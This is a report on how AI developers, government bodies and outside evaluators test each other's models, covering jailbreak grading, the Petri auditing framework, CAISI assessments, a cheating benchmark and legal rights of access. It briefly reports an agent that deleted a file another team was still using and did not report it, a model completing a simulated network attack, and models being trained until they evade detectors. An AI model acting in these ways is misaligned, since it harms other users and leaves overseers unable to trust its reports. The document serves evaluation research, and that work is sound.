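In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, and its report shows that the test setup sometimes favoured one company's models and sometimes the other's.

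One test measured whether models keep following a developer's instructions when a user pushes them not to. Human testers had found the user messages by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on Claude. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. OpenAI notes that this result is to be expected, since the messages were aimed at its own models.

For a jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit and disguised each in about 20 ways. An automatic grader scored the replies, and the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors, which affected every model but were more common for Claude.

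In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet refused bluntly, and the grader counted this as a success. Opus advised the landlord to apply lawful criteria, such as credit history, equally to everyone, and the grader counted this as a failure.

OpenAI summarised the scores in a way that made such errors more damaging. It reported each model's average score on the tenth of attempts that the grader rated most harmful. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attempts, but the grader wrongly gives 60 replies the worst score, 0, instead of 1. The model would average 0.95 over all attempts but only 0.5 over the worst 120, because half of those scores are errors.

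Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, in the exchange, Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI observed that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing. Developers probably write tests for problems they have seen or feared in their own models. An exchange gives each company new tests, but those tests may still miss a flaw that neither company has thought of.

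### Petri, CAISI and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Petri, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source framework, automates this kind of testing. An auditor model writes a scenario and plays the user and the tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models from several developers.

Petri needs only text, so it runs on almost any model. But two of its three parts, the auditor and the judge, are language models that can bias the results for or against one model family. If both are Claude models, the auditor may write the kinds of scenario that bring out Claude's flaws, and the judge may be more lenient towards Claude's way of writing. Because the code is open, an evaluator can repeat the audit with another company's models as auditor and judge and see whether the ranking changes.

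The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has no model of its own to protect. It has evaluated several Chinese models, mainly by comparing them with American ones. In an early report, it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

CAISI's later results are less one-sided. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the most cost-competitive American model, so the choice didn't favour DeepSeek.

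The size of a gap still depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking.

CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. After the testers gave it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking tasks. A capability test like this is easier to move between models than a lie detector, because testers can tell whether an attack worked regardless of the model's writing style.

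Charnock and colleagues note that an agent's tools and instructions can change its performance significantly even when the model stays the same. Tools and instructions tuned on American models could therefore make a Chinese model look less capable than it is.

The broadest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Its cheating test runs agents through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

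OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a gap much too large to come from small differences in setup. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, but with 25 scenarios, its difference from Astra is too small to mean much.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It also collects attacks through public contests in which people attack models without knowing which models they are. Contestants can adapt to each model during a contest, but when Gray Swan reuses their attacks on later models, the attacks may work best against the models they were written for.

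Gray Swan isn't fully independent either. In its change log, the company credits Meta on the cheating benchmark and lists results for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron under its own Cygnet name. A company that tests its own product alongside others' has an interest in the outcome, though neither entry shows that the results are biased.

### What the law provides

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, and perhaps weights, but it mentions neither, so a company could dispute a request for either.

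The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets different terms of access for internal and outside evaluators. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate. For outside evaluators, the code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term.

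They propose three levels of access: text with minimal information about the model, text plus partial access to its internals, and full access with comprehensive information. They match these to the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a company could give outsiders text only and still meet one of the code's standards. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

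From 2028, a new Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that California and New York require no such audits.

However, DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the company follows its published safety framework, not whether the model is safe. If the framework describes a probe that screens every request, the auditor might ask for evidence that the probe exists and works. The auditor would have no obvious reason to examine activations if the framework never mentions them.

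The Illinois audit therefore doesn't secure access to activations or weights. The EU's power might, but only for the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university group can test a new probe on Kimi K3 without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's permission to test the probe on a closed model.

### Who should build the tools

Developers have the best resources for building detectors: records of real misuse, early versions of models that misbehaved, and staff who know how each model works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement this internal work but not replace it.

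AI companies also have an interest in the results, since they can gain from testing rivals harshly and themselves leniently. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats. OpenAI's grader was less accurate on Claude's polite redirections, and only a manual review revealed how much this affected the scores.

Apollo Research argues that outside specialists can build expertise on scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers, and spread the work across several developers. These specialists would also gain experience with more than one company's models, which someone moving a tool between models needs. This depends on several companies giving them access.

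Outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In a second article, Bak-Coleman criticises the forum's independence standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back. That problem is harder to fix with a rule.

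METR's arrangement with OpenAI shows how hard it is for an outside evaluator to be completely independent. METR took no payment for its investigation, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, an amount few non-profits could easily pay themselves.

It would be reasonable for developers to supply the data, code and training methods, and for someone else to choose the target models, the test cases and the threshold. This would use the developers' knowledge without letting them evaluate their own work. The evaluator would still depend on future access, which is a good argument for a legal right to it.

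### Shared tests and secret detectors

Detectors would be easier to trust on new models if developers pooled their test cases. With labelled replies from five companies' models, researchers could tune a guard or monitor on four companies' replies and test it on the fifth's. Repeating this for each company would give five measurements of how well the tool works on models from a developer it wasn't tuned on. A shared set written mostly by one model, like the misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, can't provide these measurements.

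Companies could contribute transcripts without revealing their models' internals. To test probes, each company could run the shared prompts on its own model and report only the scores, but others would have to trust those scores or find a way to check them.

Publishing a detector lets other people find its mistakes, as Cooney and colleagues did when they found the error in the code behind Apollo's reported detection rate. But it also lets a developer train a model against the detector, either on purpose or unintentionally by using it to filter training data. The model may then learn to avoid the detector without becoming safer.

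Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, for instance, did not protect it from attacks by a different generator. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* is more hopeful about detectors that read activations. It cites early signs that they keep working under this kind of pressure, but calls for much more research.

Complete secrecy also has a drawback, since outsiders can't check whether a secret test suits one company's models better than another's. For example, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it publicly.

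Evaluators can publish the method, the error rates on each developer's models and old test cases, while keeping the current cases and the trained detector private. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. Evaluators can disclose all of this without revealing the test prompts.

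Test prompts are harder to keep secret with a closed model, because every prompt sent through a public API reaches the developer's servers. The evaluator has to write new cases regularly or rely on the developer not to save the old ones. An evaluator who runs Kimi on their own machines can use the same private test for years.
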